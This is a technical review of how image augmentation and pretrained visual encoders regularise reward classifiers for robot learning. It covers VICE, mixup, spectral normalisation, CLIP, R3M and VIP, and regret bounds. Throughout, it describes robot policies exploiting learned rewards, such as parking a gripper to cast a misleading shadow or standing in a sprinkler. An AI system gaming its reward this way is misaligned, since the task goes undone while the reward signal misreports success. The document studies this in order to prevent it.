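# Image augmentation and pretrained visual encoders as regularisers for image-based reward classifiers in robot learning

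## How an image classifier serves as a robot's reward

A reward classifier is a neural network that takes camera images of a robot at work and outputs the probability that the robot has completed its task. Engineers use this probability as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries actions and shifts towards those that brought higher rewards. The network that picks the actions is called the policy. Because the policy also learns from the classifier's mistakes, researchers have looked for ways to make these classifiers more reliable without collecting many more images. Two that take relatively little effort are augmentation, which randomly changes the training images without changing their labels, and pretrained visual encoders, which are networks that have already learned from large collections of images or video to turn a picture into a list of numbers. Both act as regularisers,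 meaning they limit what a network can learn from a small training set, in the hope that what it does learn also applies to new images.

A robot trained in simulation does not need a reward classifier, because a program can read the position of every object directly. On a real robot, someone has to measure those positions. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of instruments used in earlier work: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and an accelerometer to register the state of a door. Each new task needs new instruments, and the robot can learn only where they are installed. A camera is usually there already, because the policy takes its images as input. Some goals are also hard to express as a measurement. When Singh and colleagues rewarded an arm for bringing its gripper to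 the right end position in a cloth-draping task, the gripper went straight there without draping the cloth over the box.

### From labelled photographs to a number

Take a robot that has to open a drawer. A person can tell from a photograph whether the drawer is open, but a training run produces tens or hundreds of thousands of images, far too many to label by hand. So an engineer labels a few hundred, some with the drawer open (success) and some with it shut or barely ajar (failure), and trains a network on those. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. If p is the probability of success that the network outputs, the loss is −log p for an image labelled success and −log(1 − p) for an image labelled failure, so confident mistakes cost the most. From then on the reward for an image s is

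r(s) = log p(success | s).

This reward is never positive and approaches zero as the classifier's output p approaches 1: p = 0.99 gives −0.01, p = 0.5 gives −0.69, and p = 0.01 gives −4.6. Using the logarithm instead of p itself magnifies differences between low probabilities. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds about 2.3 to the reward, as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so a drawer opened by a finger's width can bring a better reward than a shut one even though the classifier scores both as failures. Singh and colleagues observe that log-probabilities often climb smoothly as the robot nears its goal, which gives the learning algorithm a direction to follow. But if a classifier's output jumps from 0.001 to 0.999 as the drawer passes some threshold, the robot gets almost no guidance before that point.

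The logarithm also has a theoretical interpretation. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) treats success as a random event and the reward as the log-probability of that event. Adding logarithms over an episode gives the logarithm of a product, so a policy that maximises the total reward maximises (leaving aside a term that keeps its actions varied) the probability that the event holds at every step. This suits balancing a pole better than opening a drawer, and the paper derives a second version for events that only have to happen once. The plain formula became the usual choice in practice, and *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a software package for training real robots, uses it unchanged.

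A classifier can also express goals that a single target photograph cannot. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. A reward based on similarity to one goal image would teach the robot to put every book in the same slot. The classifier was trained on examples of books in different slots, and the robot learned to use whichever was nearest.

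### Misjudging a new scene, and being exploited

The drawer classifier may work well in the laboratory but mistake some shut drawers for open ones, and some open drawers for shut ones, when the engineer moves the robot to a kitchen with darker wood, evening light and a knob instead of a handle. The likely cause is a shortcut feature, a visual property that accompanies success in the training images but is not what makes the task a success. If the engineer photographed the shut drawer in the morning and the open drawer in the afternoon, the angle of the sunlight separates the two sets of pictures as well as the drawer's position does, and the cross-entropy loss does not favour the drawer's position. The engineer can measure this failure of generalisation fairly easily by recording images in the new kitchen, labelling them and counting the classifier's errors. This gives the held-out accuracy,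 which is the accuracy on recorded images that played no part in training and that no policy chose.

Even if the robot stays in the laboratory, with the same drawer and the same light, and held-out accuracy there is excellent, the policy can still learn the wrong behaviour. In one of the thousands of motions it tries, the gripper might stop in front of the cabinet so that its shadow resembles the dark gap above an open drawer, which raises the classifier's output. The learning algorithm makes high-reward motions more frequent, so an hour later the robot could be parking its gripper in front of a shut drawer every time. The image is a false positive, a failed state that the classifier scores as a success. A policy that raises its reward by reaching false positives instead of doing the task is exploiting the classifier.

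The two failures call for different measurements because they depend on different parts of the classifier's behaviour. Held-out accuracy is an average over a fixed set of images. Exploitation depends on the highest-scoring failed images that the robot can physically produce, which an average barely reflects. For example, Singh and colleagues' bookshelf robot trained for about 19,000 steps. A classifier that wrongly passed one failed image in a thousand would do very well in a held-out test, but it would still wrongly pass around 19 images in a run of that length if the robot moved at random. Learning would then steer the robot back towards those images. Conversely, a classifier that fails in every other kitchen may be safe to optimise in the one it was trained in.

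How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that picking the best of several finished attempts requires only that the scores rank them correctly, whereas during training the policy optimises against the reward.

Singh and colleagues trained a classifier once, kept it fixed, and ran reinforcement learning on its output for three real-robot tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and shelving a book. The final policies succeeded in none of ten trials on any task. We cannot tell from success rates alone how much of this was due to policies exploiting the classifier and how much to a reward too flat to learn from, and Singh and colleagues worried about both. They say that the degree of exploitation depends strongly on which failures the training set contains,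 and that only a set covering every failure the robot might reach would rule it out. Seven years later, Liang and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about far larger models: a success judge can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover, unless it can work out the difference from the instruction.

### Using the policy's own images as negatives

Variational inverse control with events (VICE), a method from Fu and colleagues, trains the reward classifier on failures the policy produces, because nobody can photograph every way of failing to open a drawer in advance. It starts with success examples and no failures. The robot runs its current policy and stores what it encounters. The classifier then trains to separate the success examples from everything the policy has produced, all of which gets the label "failure". The policy trains on the updated reward,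 and the cycle repeats. A reward classifier that keeps learning in this way is a discriminator. Luo and colleagues compare the arrangement to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

In the drawer example, the image with the misleading shadow now enters the training set as a failure soon after the robot first produces it. The next update lowers its score, so the robot no longer gets a high reward for parking the gripper there. The policy may find another false positive, but that image enters the training set as well. A fixed classifier would reward a false positive for the whole run, whereas a discriminator does so only until it learns to tell the image from the success examples. This makes a discriminator harder to exploit, but if the network cannot separate the shadow from the gap, it will keep rewarding both.

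Fu and colleagues compared a fixed classifier with VICE in simulation, measuring how far from the goal the robot or object ended up. In a maze seen from above, the distance was 0.35 with the fixed classifier and 0.20 with VICE. For an arm pushing a cylinder, also using camera images, the distances were 0.25 and 0.09. For a four-legged robot that had to crawl to a point three metres away, they were 2.71 and 0.64, so it made little progress with the fixed classifier. This robot used joint angles and coordinates instead of images. The differences are large, but the fixed classifier learned from a weak set of failures, the states that a robot visited while moving at random. A robot arm moving at random rarely produces a near miss. An engineer who photographed half-open drawers and badly placed grippers would give a fixed classifier a better chance.

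Once the policy learns to open the drawer, the method adds its pictures of open drawers to the training set as failures too. The success examples carry the opposite label, so if the two sets of pictures become indistinguishable, the classifier's output settles around one half. This is acceptable as a reward, since no other image scores higher, but it makes the final network a poor success detector for any other purpose.

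Overfitting is the more serious problem. A discriminator with only a few success photographs can learn to recognise those particular photographs, by the camera exposure or a cup left on the counter, and give a low score to everything the policy does, however good. Singh and colleagues say VICE usually needs around 50,000 goal examples when the input is images. They used only 80 per task by having the robot also query a person. At fixed intervals it showed the user the highest-scoring image since the last query and asked whether it was a success, 25 to 75 times per run. With these queries, their version of VICE succeeded in all ten trials on all three real tasks. Without them, it succeeded every time at draping, in 60% of trials with the books and never with the mug. So negatives from the policy were not enough by themselves when success examples were scarce, as they usually are in robotics.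 Regularisers are meant to address this problem.

### Regularisers that change the images

A random crop cuts a patch from a random place in the image. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) cuts an 84-by-84-pixel patch from a 100-by-100 frame. A random shift is similar but discards little of the image. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) pads an 84-by-84 image with four pixels on each side, repeating the border pixels, then cuts out a random 84-by-84 window. This moves the picture by up to four pixels in each direction, giving 81 possible versions of every image. All of them keep the same label, so the network cannot lower its loss by relying on exact positions. Colour jitter converts the image from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and brightness and adds random noise to those three channels, which makes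 the exact colour of the wood or the light a less reliable guide to the label. Other common choices add noise to individual pixels or cover a small patch in black.

All of these augmentations are valid only if the label stays correct after the image is changed. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that this is less safe to assume in control than in ordinary image recognition, where an upside-down cat is still a cat. If a crop removes the front edge of the drawer from an image labelled "success", the label stays, but no one could tell from the image whether the drawer is open. Strong colour jitter would ruin a classifier for the task of opening the red drawer and leaving the blue one shut.

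Three studies from 2020 established image augmentation in reinforcement learning from pixels, but they used it to train the policy and its value estimates rather than a reward classifier. In *CURL*, Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020) trained an encoder to give matching outputs for two altered versions of the same image while the policy learned from those outputs. Laskin and colleagues dropped this extra objective and fed altered images directly to the learning algorithm. Random crops and random translations helped most among the changes they tried. Kostrikov and colleagues found that, without augmentation, performance on simulated control tasks fell as they moved from an image encoder with 220,000 parameters towards one with 2.4 million, a sign of overfitting. Random shifts nearly closed the gap. In all three studies, the simulator supplied a correct reward, so the experiments do not test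 whether augmentation makes a learned reward harder to exploit.

Mixup alters the label along with the image. It takes two training images sᵢ and sⱼ with labels yᵢ and yⱼ and trains the network on their weighted averages:

s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With a large α, most mixtures are close to half and half. As α approaches zero, the mixtures become the original images and, as *mixup* (2017) notes, the method becomes ordinary training. A blend of 70% open drawer and 30% shut drawer looks like a double exposure, and its target is 0.7. Training on such blends discourages abrupt jumps in the output between the two classes. An ordinary network can change its output drastically after a tiny change in the image, which gives the robot a nearly all-or-nothing reward. Singh and colleagues used mixup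 to address this, and found that it made the learned reward smoother and easier to train on.

### Regularisers that constrain the network

Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty pursue smoothness without touching the pictures. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, give the definitions for a discriminator D. Spectral normalisation divides the weight matrix of each layer by its largest singular value, which is the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. With suitable activation functions between the layers, the whole network then obeys

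|D(x₂) − D(x₁)| ≤ ‖x₂ − x₁‖,

so the output can never change by more than the input does. It holds for every pair of inputs, including images the robot has yet to produce. The catch is the ruler on the right-hand side. Switching on a lamp changes every pixel in the frame, while opening the drawer by two centimetres changes a narrow strip, so the bound allows the lamp a much bigger effect on the score than the drawer.

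The gradient penalty adds a term to the training loss:

λ(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − k)².

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and x̂ is a random mixture of a success example and an example from the policy, much as in mixup. The gradient ∇D measures how steeply the output changes around x̂. With k = 0 the term penalises any steepness, and with k = 1 it pulls the steepness towards one. Unlike spectral normalisation, it does not guarantee a limit on the steepness, because it acts only at the mixtures sampled during training.

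Orsini and colleagues compared these options in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents on ten simulated tasks, judging each setting by how well the agents then did the real task. Spectral normalisation performed best overall. The gradient penalty was slightly behind, level with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps weights small. Both are standard tools that were not designed for discriminators. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, but mattered more on hard tasks and when the examples came from people rather than another trained agent. The discriminators read physical quantities such as joint positions, not camera images, so it is only a reasonable guess that the ranking also holds for a reward classifier. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*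 (2025) also reports that spectral normalisation seemed to steady training, but does not test this rigorously.

A frozen encoder is a much blunter constraint. The engineer takes a network φ that someone else has pretrained, passes each image through it to get a feature vector φ(s), and never changes its weights. A small trainable network, called the head, turns that vector into a probability. The simplest head computes p = σ(w·φ(s) + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. ResNet-50, a common image network, outputs 2,048 numbers per image, so this head has 2,049 weights to learn, while the encoder's more than 20 million weights stay fixed. A few hundred labelled photographs can train 2,049 weights much better than they can train 20 million, but the head can use only the information the encoder has kept. If φ gives nearly the same vector for a shut drawer and one that is slightly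 open, more labels won't let the head separate them.

### What three pretrained encoders learned to keep

The information an encoder keeps depends on its pretraining objective. Much of the robotics work in this area builds on three encoders from 2021 and 2022, whose objectives differ a good deal.

Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) pretrained R3M, a visual encoder, on Ego4D, which contains more than 3,500 hours of video of people cooking, assembling things and going about their day. The training objective has three parts. A time-contrastive loss requires frames close together in a video to have more similar vectors than frames far apart or from different videos, which encourages the features to track how a scene changes. A language loss trains a small network to score how far a video has carried out its written description, given the vectors of an early and a later frame. The score should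 rise as the video proceeds and drop for the wrong description, which encourages the vectors to represent things people mention, such as an apple or a plate. A penalty on the size of the vector's entries discourages keeping anything else, especially backgrounds. Nair and colleagues tested the frozen encoder as the input to policies that imitate demonstrations, where it beat the alternatives, but this does not test how well it works in a reward.

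In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) used the same videos without the descriptions. Their encoder, VIP, treats every clip as an attempt to reach its own last frame. Each frame before the goal has a reward of −1, so the value of a frame is minus the (discounted) number of steps left. The objective trains the encoder so that the distance ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ between a frame o and the goal frame g matches that number of steps. The encoder therefore keeps features that help predict the time remaining. For a drawer, these certainly include how far it has slid out, but they also include the approach of the hand, because the objective doesn't separate the thing that has to change from the things that change along with it. Ma and colleagues intended the distance itself to serve as a reward, without a head.

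*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model from outside robotics. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step encodes 32,768 pairs as vectors and compares every image with every text, more than a billion combinations. The loss raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the rest. This favours image features that help pick out the right caption among 32,768, such as kinds of objects, places and legible writing. Internet captions seldom mention whether a drawer is open by two centimetres or ten, so the objective does little to make the encoder preserve that difference.

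Image augmentation and pretrained encoders overlap as remedies, because Radford and colleagues used random crops to pretrain CLIP, and Nair and colleagues did the same for R3M. A classifier built on either encoder therefore already has some augmentation built in.

Most reward models of 2026 instead start from a vision-language model, a large network pretrained to answer in text about images, and fine-tune it on successes and failures from many robots and tasks. Liang and colleagues survey 114 reward models that draw on large pretrained networks, including Robometer, which adds separate heads for progress, success and preference to one such network. *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tunes one to grade a whole video from 1 to 5. Some of these systems still use a frozen encoder. *RoboJev* (2026), a success detector, freezes its pretrained vision encoder and adapts only the language part, and Rewarding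 DINO, also in the survey, uses a light head on frozen image and text features.

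## What augmentation and frozen encoders can and cannot remove in theory

A short formula shows which features augmentation can stop a reward classifier from using. Let x be an image, y its label and f the classifier. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, write augmented training as the search for the classifier with the lowest value of

(1/m) Σᵢ E_g[ℓ(f(gxᵢ), yᵢ)].

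Here m is the number of training images, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, g is a random transformation such as a crop, and E_g averages over all the transformations the engineer allows. In practice, training uses only a sample of them.

Suppose a classifier relies only on one property of the image, such as the angle of the shadows, and no allowed transformation g changes that property. Then f(gx) equals f(x) for every g, so averaging over the transformations leaves the classifier's loss the same as it was without augmentation, and augmentation adds no penalty for using the shortcut.

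Suppose the classifier relies on the exact colour of the wood, and g scrambles colours. The classifier then gives different outputs for different versions of one photograph, although the label stays the same. The cross-entropy loss is convex in the logit, the number that the classifier converts into a probability, so giving every version the average of those logits would make the average loss at least as low. Augmentation therefore pushes the network towards giving all versions of an image the same score. It acts as an invariance constraint, but only on features that the transformations change.

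Augmentation encourages invariance but does not guarantee it. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) compares augmentation with averaging the network's features over the transformed copies, and finds that averaging gives the lower expected loss when the loss is convex. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) cite earlier evidence that networks trained with extensive shifts and rescaling can still react to a one-pixel shift in images far from the training data. A policy may well produce such images while it is being trained.

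Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) prove in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that augmentation reliably reduces the variance of what the network learns, provided that the transformations leave the distribution of images roughly unchanged.

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) describe the same constraint in causal terms in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*. To break the link between an open drawer and afternoon light, an engineer could photograph open drawers in the morning. Changing the colours of existing photographs imitates that experiment only if the results look like photographs taken in morning light. Darkening an afternoon photograph does not achieve this, because the shadows stay in their afternoon positions. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer usually cannot check whether an augmentation covers every misleading feature or whether it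 also damages useful ones.

They do offer a partial test, which is to train a network to predict the source of an image (for the drawer, the morning or the afternoon session) under each candidate augmentation, and keep the augmentation for which its accuracy is lowest. An engineer would also want to check that the reward label can still be predicted from the augmented images, because an augmentation that blacked out the whole image would pass the first test.

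### Crop, colour jitter and noise

A random crop or shift moves everything in the frame together, so it weakens shortcuts that depend on absolute position, such as the gripper always stopping in the same column of pixels in the success images. It doesn't change the colours, the lighting or the distances between objects. If a cup stood beside the cabinet only in the success images, the classifier can still use it to predict success.

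Random cropping can fail to remove even a shortcut based on position. Shen and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs in 32-by-32-pixel pictures, after adding a row of random pixels to the upper half of some cat pictures and the lower half of some dog pictures. Random 28-by-28 crops moved a row at height 9 to somewhere between 5 and 9, so it always stayed in the upper half. The row's position still perfectly predicted the class in every picture that had one, yet the network did better on clean test pictures than one trained without random crops.

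Shen and colleagues argue that features compete during training. In a simplified two-layer network, the weight on a true feature grows faster the more images contain it, and the weight on a shortcut grows with the difference between its frequencies in the two classes. Once the network fits all the training images, the gradient of the loss is almost zero, so the slower features stay unlearned. Scattering a shortcut over several positions slows its learning, which gives the network more time to learn the true feature. Shen and colleagues prove this for random noise and only sketch the argument for shortcuts. If they are right, augmentation can help against a shortcut that it doesn't remove, but how much it helps depends on the speed of learning and is hard to predict.

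Random crops do harm when the evidence of success lies near the edge of the image. An 84-pixel crop from a 100-pixel image can start at 17 horizontal positions. If the image covers half a metre, each pixel is 5 millimetres wide, and a gap of a few millimetres between a drawer and its frame fills about one column. If that is the fifth column from the left, only 5 of the 17 positions keep it. In the other 12, the network can lower its loss only by using something else that correlates with success. Cropping too much can therefore increase reliance on shortcuts. Shifts also make a goal ambiguous when it is defined only by position in the image, such as "push the block to this spot" on a bare table.

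Colour jitter makes a reward classifier less sensitive to differences in lighting, camera exposure and paint, but not to the angle of a shadow or the position of a cup. When a task names a colour, shifting the hue too far can make the label wrong. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, and a shift of 120 degrees turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. If the task is to lift the red cube and green and blue cubes lie beside it, this shift makes an image of success look like the robot lifting the green cube, but the image is still labelled "success". A shift of a few degrees is harmless because red still looks red.

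Noise on individual pixels hides fine detail, such as a faint texture or the fixed pattern of a camera sensor. It hardly affects large features, because averaging over n pixels divides the noise by √n. Noise with a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels (out of 256) changes the average brightness of an 84-by-84 image by only about 0.3 levels, so a classifier can still use lighting as a shortcut. Over a gap that covers ten pixels, the same noise changes the average by about 8 levels, enough to hide a faint gap. Pixel noise is therefore a poor remedy for most shortcuts of concern in a robot laboratory, and it is risky where the visible sign of success is a thin line or a small indicator light.

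The strength of an augmentation matters as well as its type. Bouyahia and colleagues bound the difference between a network's training loss and its loss on new images by the sum of three terms: how far augmentation moves the images from the original distribution, how much the network depends on the particular training images, and how much it depends on the particular transformations drawn. Larger transformations can reduce dependence on the training images, but the other two terms can then grow. The bound therefore favours moderate augmentation, but it does not define what counts as moderate for a given drawer.

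### What a frozen encoder leaves for the head

A frozen encoder keeps the invariances it learned in pretraining. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) pretrained the same kind of encoder with crops only, with colour changes only, and with the full set of augmentations. They then froze each one and trained policies on its features to imitate demonstrations. The colour-only encoder did clearly worse in three of four groups of simulated tasks, while the crop-only encoder did best on average. They also found that features from early layers suited fine manipulation, while those from later layers suited navigation towards a target image. The experiments used no learned reward, but a reward head would receive the same features.

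For a frozen encoder φ with the simplest head, p = σ(w·φ(x) + b), the logits of two images x₁ and x₂ obey

|logit(x₁) − logit(x₂)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖.

Images with identical feature vectors get identical rewards, even if their labels differ. If the vectors are close but not identical, the head can separate the images only with large weights. For example, if all feature vectors have length 1, a success and a failure with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart. To score the success at 0.9 and the failure at 0.1, the head needs a weight vector of length 14 or more. At a similarity of 0.999, it needs a length of at least 98. Weights this large also magnify every other small change in the same direction, which makes the head easier to exploit. Weight decay would prevent the head from learning such large weights.

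*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) found such feature collisions by searching two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encodes with a similarity above 0.95 but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, puts below 0.6. A benchmark built from such pairs covers nine kinds of difference, with 15 pairs each. According to *un$^2$CLIP* (2025), these include orientation, position, colour, and state and condition, any of which can determine whether a robot has succeeded. A model passes a pair only if it matches both images to the right captions. In *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025), one version of CLIP passed 12.6% of the pairs, and 15.6% after further training to bring its features closer to DINOv2's. On state and condition, the category closest to whether a drawer is open or shut, it fell from four pairs out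 of 15 to three.

These scores probably overstate what CLIP would miss in a reward classifier, because they depend on matching images to text, whereas a trained head reads the image features directly. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear classifiers on CLIP's image features could pick out an object with an unusual combination of colour and shape, a test on which caption matching failed. An engineer can check whether an encoder separates the two states of a drawer by training a head on a few dozen pictures of each.

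An encoder can also keep a feature that the engineer would rather lose. In the fixed representations studied in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), a linear layer could predict both the true label and the shortcut well, so a head trained on biased images can pick up either. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, shows that retraining only the last layer greatly reduces reliance on a shortcut if the new images break its link with the label. A few dozen photographs of open drawers taken in the morning might be enough. But as *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) notes, retraining changes how much each feature contributes to the output and leaves the shortcut as easy to read from the features as before. Any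 small weight left on the shortcut is harmless for held-out accuracy but may not be when a policy is optimised against the classifier.

### A shortcut with a smaller weight

Take a classifier with two features. Let r be the true progress of the task, from 0 (failed) to 1 (done), and let s be a shortcut, for instance the darkness of a shadow near the drawer. In the training images s lies between 0 and 1. The classifier has learned

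logit = 4r + s − 3.

The classifier makes no mistakes on the recorded images, where failures score at most 0.12 (r = 0, s = 1) and successes at least 0.73 (r = 1, s = 0). Suppose a policy then finds a way to produce s = 5 with the drawer shut. The logit is 2 and the score is 0.88, so the policy gets more reward for parking the gripper where it casts a very dark shadow than for opening the drawer without a shadow.

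Suppose a regulariser halves the weight on s. The same trick now has a logit of −0.5 and a score of 0.38, well below the true success at 0.73. But at s = 8 the logit is 1, and the shut drawer scores the same as the opened one. In general, with weight w on the shortcut, the policy needs s = 4/w to match the true success. This is 4 at the original weight, 8 at half and 40 at a tenth, and only a weight of zero prevents the false positive at every value of s.

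| Classifier | True success (r = 1, s = 0) | Shut drawer, s = 5 | Shut drawer, s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Weight on s halved | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| All weights halved | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Halving the weight on s can still be enough, because it takes a darker shadow to produce a false success. If the arm cannot physically produce a shadow darker than s = 6, this solves the problem for this robot in this room, though a brighter lamp might bring it back. The regulariser in the last row of the table shrinks everything equally, including the constant. This makes all the scores less confident but doesn't change their order, so a shut drawer with s = 5 still scores higher than a true success. Halving the weight on s alone requires something that treats s differently from r. Augmentation can do that if it changes s and not r, and so can new images in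 which s is no longer correlated with success.

### Why low error does not bound the policy's loss

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) argues that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the true reward the best possible policy would earn minus the true reward the trained policy earns. For example, the two-feature classifier makes no errors on recorded images, but the policy trained on its reward never opens the drawer.

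A guarantee would need to bound the learned reward's error on the images that policies produce. Let ε be the reward's average error on the training distribution. For any policy, let C be the largest ratio, over all images, of an image's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the data. The average error on the policy's own images is then at most Cε. If the trained policy exactly maximises the learned reward, its regret is at most ε times the sum of its own C and the best policy's C.

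If every image the robot can reach has some share in the data, a low enough error guarantees low regret, but the error may have to be very low. Suppose one kind of failed image makes up a thousandth of the data, and the classifier is wrong about all images of that kind and no others. Its training error is 0.1%. A policy that produces only such images has C = 1,000, and the classifier is wrong about all of them. To keep the error below 5% for every such policy, the training error would have to be under 0.005%. For any training error above zero, one can construct a data distribution in which a disastrous failure is rarer than that, so the classifier may be completely wrong about it. Camera images make this worse, because most of the pictures a robot could produce have practically no share in the data.

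Fitting the data perfectly does not help a method choose between actions the data never cover. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves this with three actions. The data contain only the first, which always earns 0. In one possible world the second action earns 1 and the third earns 0, and in another these rewards are swapped. Both worlds fit the data exactly, so any method that learns from the data alone will do badly in at least one of them, and more data of the same kind will not help.

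Research on language models uses a slightly different form of the same ratio. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines a coverage coefficient as the reward error under a policy, measured against a baseline policy, divided by the root-mean-square error on the data. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual remedy is pessimism, which means using a reward estimate that is very probably too low, with the largest deductions where data are scarce. The classifiers described so far make no such deduction and can be most confident where they have no training data, as the score of 0.99 at s = 8 illustrates.

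The gap also appears in experiments with simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of robot runs, using weight decay and early stopping. On new pairs, the networks chose the better run 93% to 98% of the time. Policies trained on these rewards reached a target in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for policies trained on the true reward. The success rates were 60% compared with 99% for feeding a person, and 1% compared with 97% for scratching an itch. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction. Its reward kept rising as the spoon passed behind the patient's head. These networks took positions and velocities as input, which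 offer far fewer shortcuts than camera images.

Regularising the classifier can lower ε and make errors outside the data less extreme. Augmentation also widens the data, since a shifted or recoloured copy of a recorded failure counts as covered, but it does not add failures with new arrangements of objects. None of these effects stops the policy from going where C is large.

A penalty on the policy does address C. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy under which the learned and the true reward have a correlation ρ. They measure how far a new policy has moved from the base policy with a quantity χ², the average of (frequency under the new policy ÷ frequency under the base policy) − 1 over everything the new policy does. They prove that

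true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Take ρ = 0.9 and a policy that has gained two standard deviations in learned reward. If χ² is 9, it has truly gained at least 0.77. If χ² is 25, the bound is slightly negative and no longer guarantees any improvement. The theorem also requires that the new policy never enter a state that the base policy never visits, so a completely new false positive falls outside it.

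One of their tests resembles a case where a camera is fooled, although its reward is hand-written rather than learned. A simulated robot waters tomatoes, and the reward function also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The base policy had a true reward of 5.9. Optimising the flawed reward without a penalty lowered this to 2.4, while adding the χ² penalty raised it to 9.2. Tien and colleagues found that a similar penalty made performance worse because the policy exploited the penalty too. Both studies used an additional network to estimate how far the policy had moved, and the theorem does not cover that network's errors.

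### Why a generic regulariser cannot pick the right block

A robot has to lift a red block while a blue one lies nearby. The reward classifier is a discriminator that separates images of expert demonstrations from images of the policy's behaviour. It must be able to detect the red block's position for its reward to reflect lifting. A network that can locate a red block can also locate a blue one. If the blue block happened to lie in particular places during the demonstrations, its position also distinguishes the two sets of images.

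Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) argue in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that no generic regulariser can resolve this. The problem is one of identifiability, because the data and the regulariser together do not determine which feature is the right one. In the simplest case, let a and b be measurements of the red and the blue block that separate the images equally well, so that every classifier wₐa + w_b b with wₐ + w_b = 1 fits the data equally well. Weight decay minimises wₐ² + w_b², which gives each block a weight of one half. Swapping the names of the blocks would change neither the data nor the penalty, so neither can favour the red block. Dropout and limits on steepness fail for the same reason. Random shifts do not help because they move both blocks together, and strong colour jitter erases the one visible difference between them.

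Stronger regularisation can even make a discriminator rely more on irrelevant features. Żołna and colleagues point out that the irrelevant feature is often easier to learn, in which case a tighter limit on the network favours it. The problem also grows as the policy improves. As the policy gets better at lifting, its red block ends up where the expert's does, so the discriminator can no longer use that position to distinguish the policy's data from the expert's. It can still use the blue block's position, and relies on it more and more.

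When a relevant and an irrelevant feature predict the labels equally well, only outside information can show which one to ignore. An engineer who digitally moves the blue block around in the training images supplies that information, having decided that the block doesn't matter. Żołna and colleagues supply it through a second set of images, such as the first frames of each run, taken before the expert or the policy has made any progress on the task. Any difference between expert and policy in those frames must be irrelevant to the task, so their method, TRAIL, trains the discriminator to do no better than chance at telling them apart there.

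## Controlled experiments on reward classifiers with and without augmentation

Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL on simulated robot arms, comparing the same discriminators with and without augmentation. Most experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2023 and use small networks and low-resolution images. They are dated by 2026 standards, since most new reward models now start from large vision-language models, and their scores don't carry over to such models. They are still useful because they switch a single regulariser on and off, which researchers seldom do with later systems.

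Nearly all of these experiments use generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which works like VICE except that the discriminator's positive examples come from complete expert demonstrations instead of images of successful outcomes.

### Lifting a block with and without distractors

The main task was to lift a red block with a simulated Sawyer arm in a workspace 35 centimetres square. A person steered the arm through 100 demonstrations. Two cameras filmed the scene, and the discriminator received their images at 48 by 48 pixels. The simulator gave one point for every time step in which the block was raised, up to 200 per episode, but Żołna and colleagues used these points only to evaluate the policies. A harder version added a blue and a green block, which were irrelevant to the task.

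The augmentation randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of each image, cropped it, rotated it and added noise. It also dropped one of the cameras at random. All of these changes were switched on or off together.

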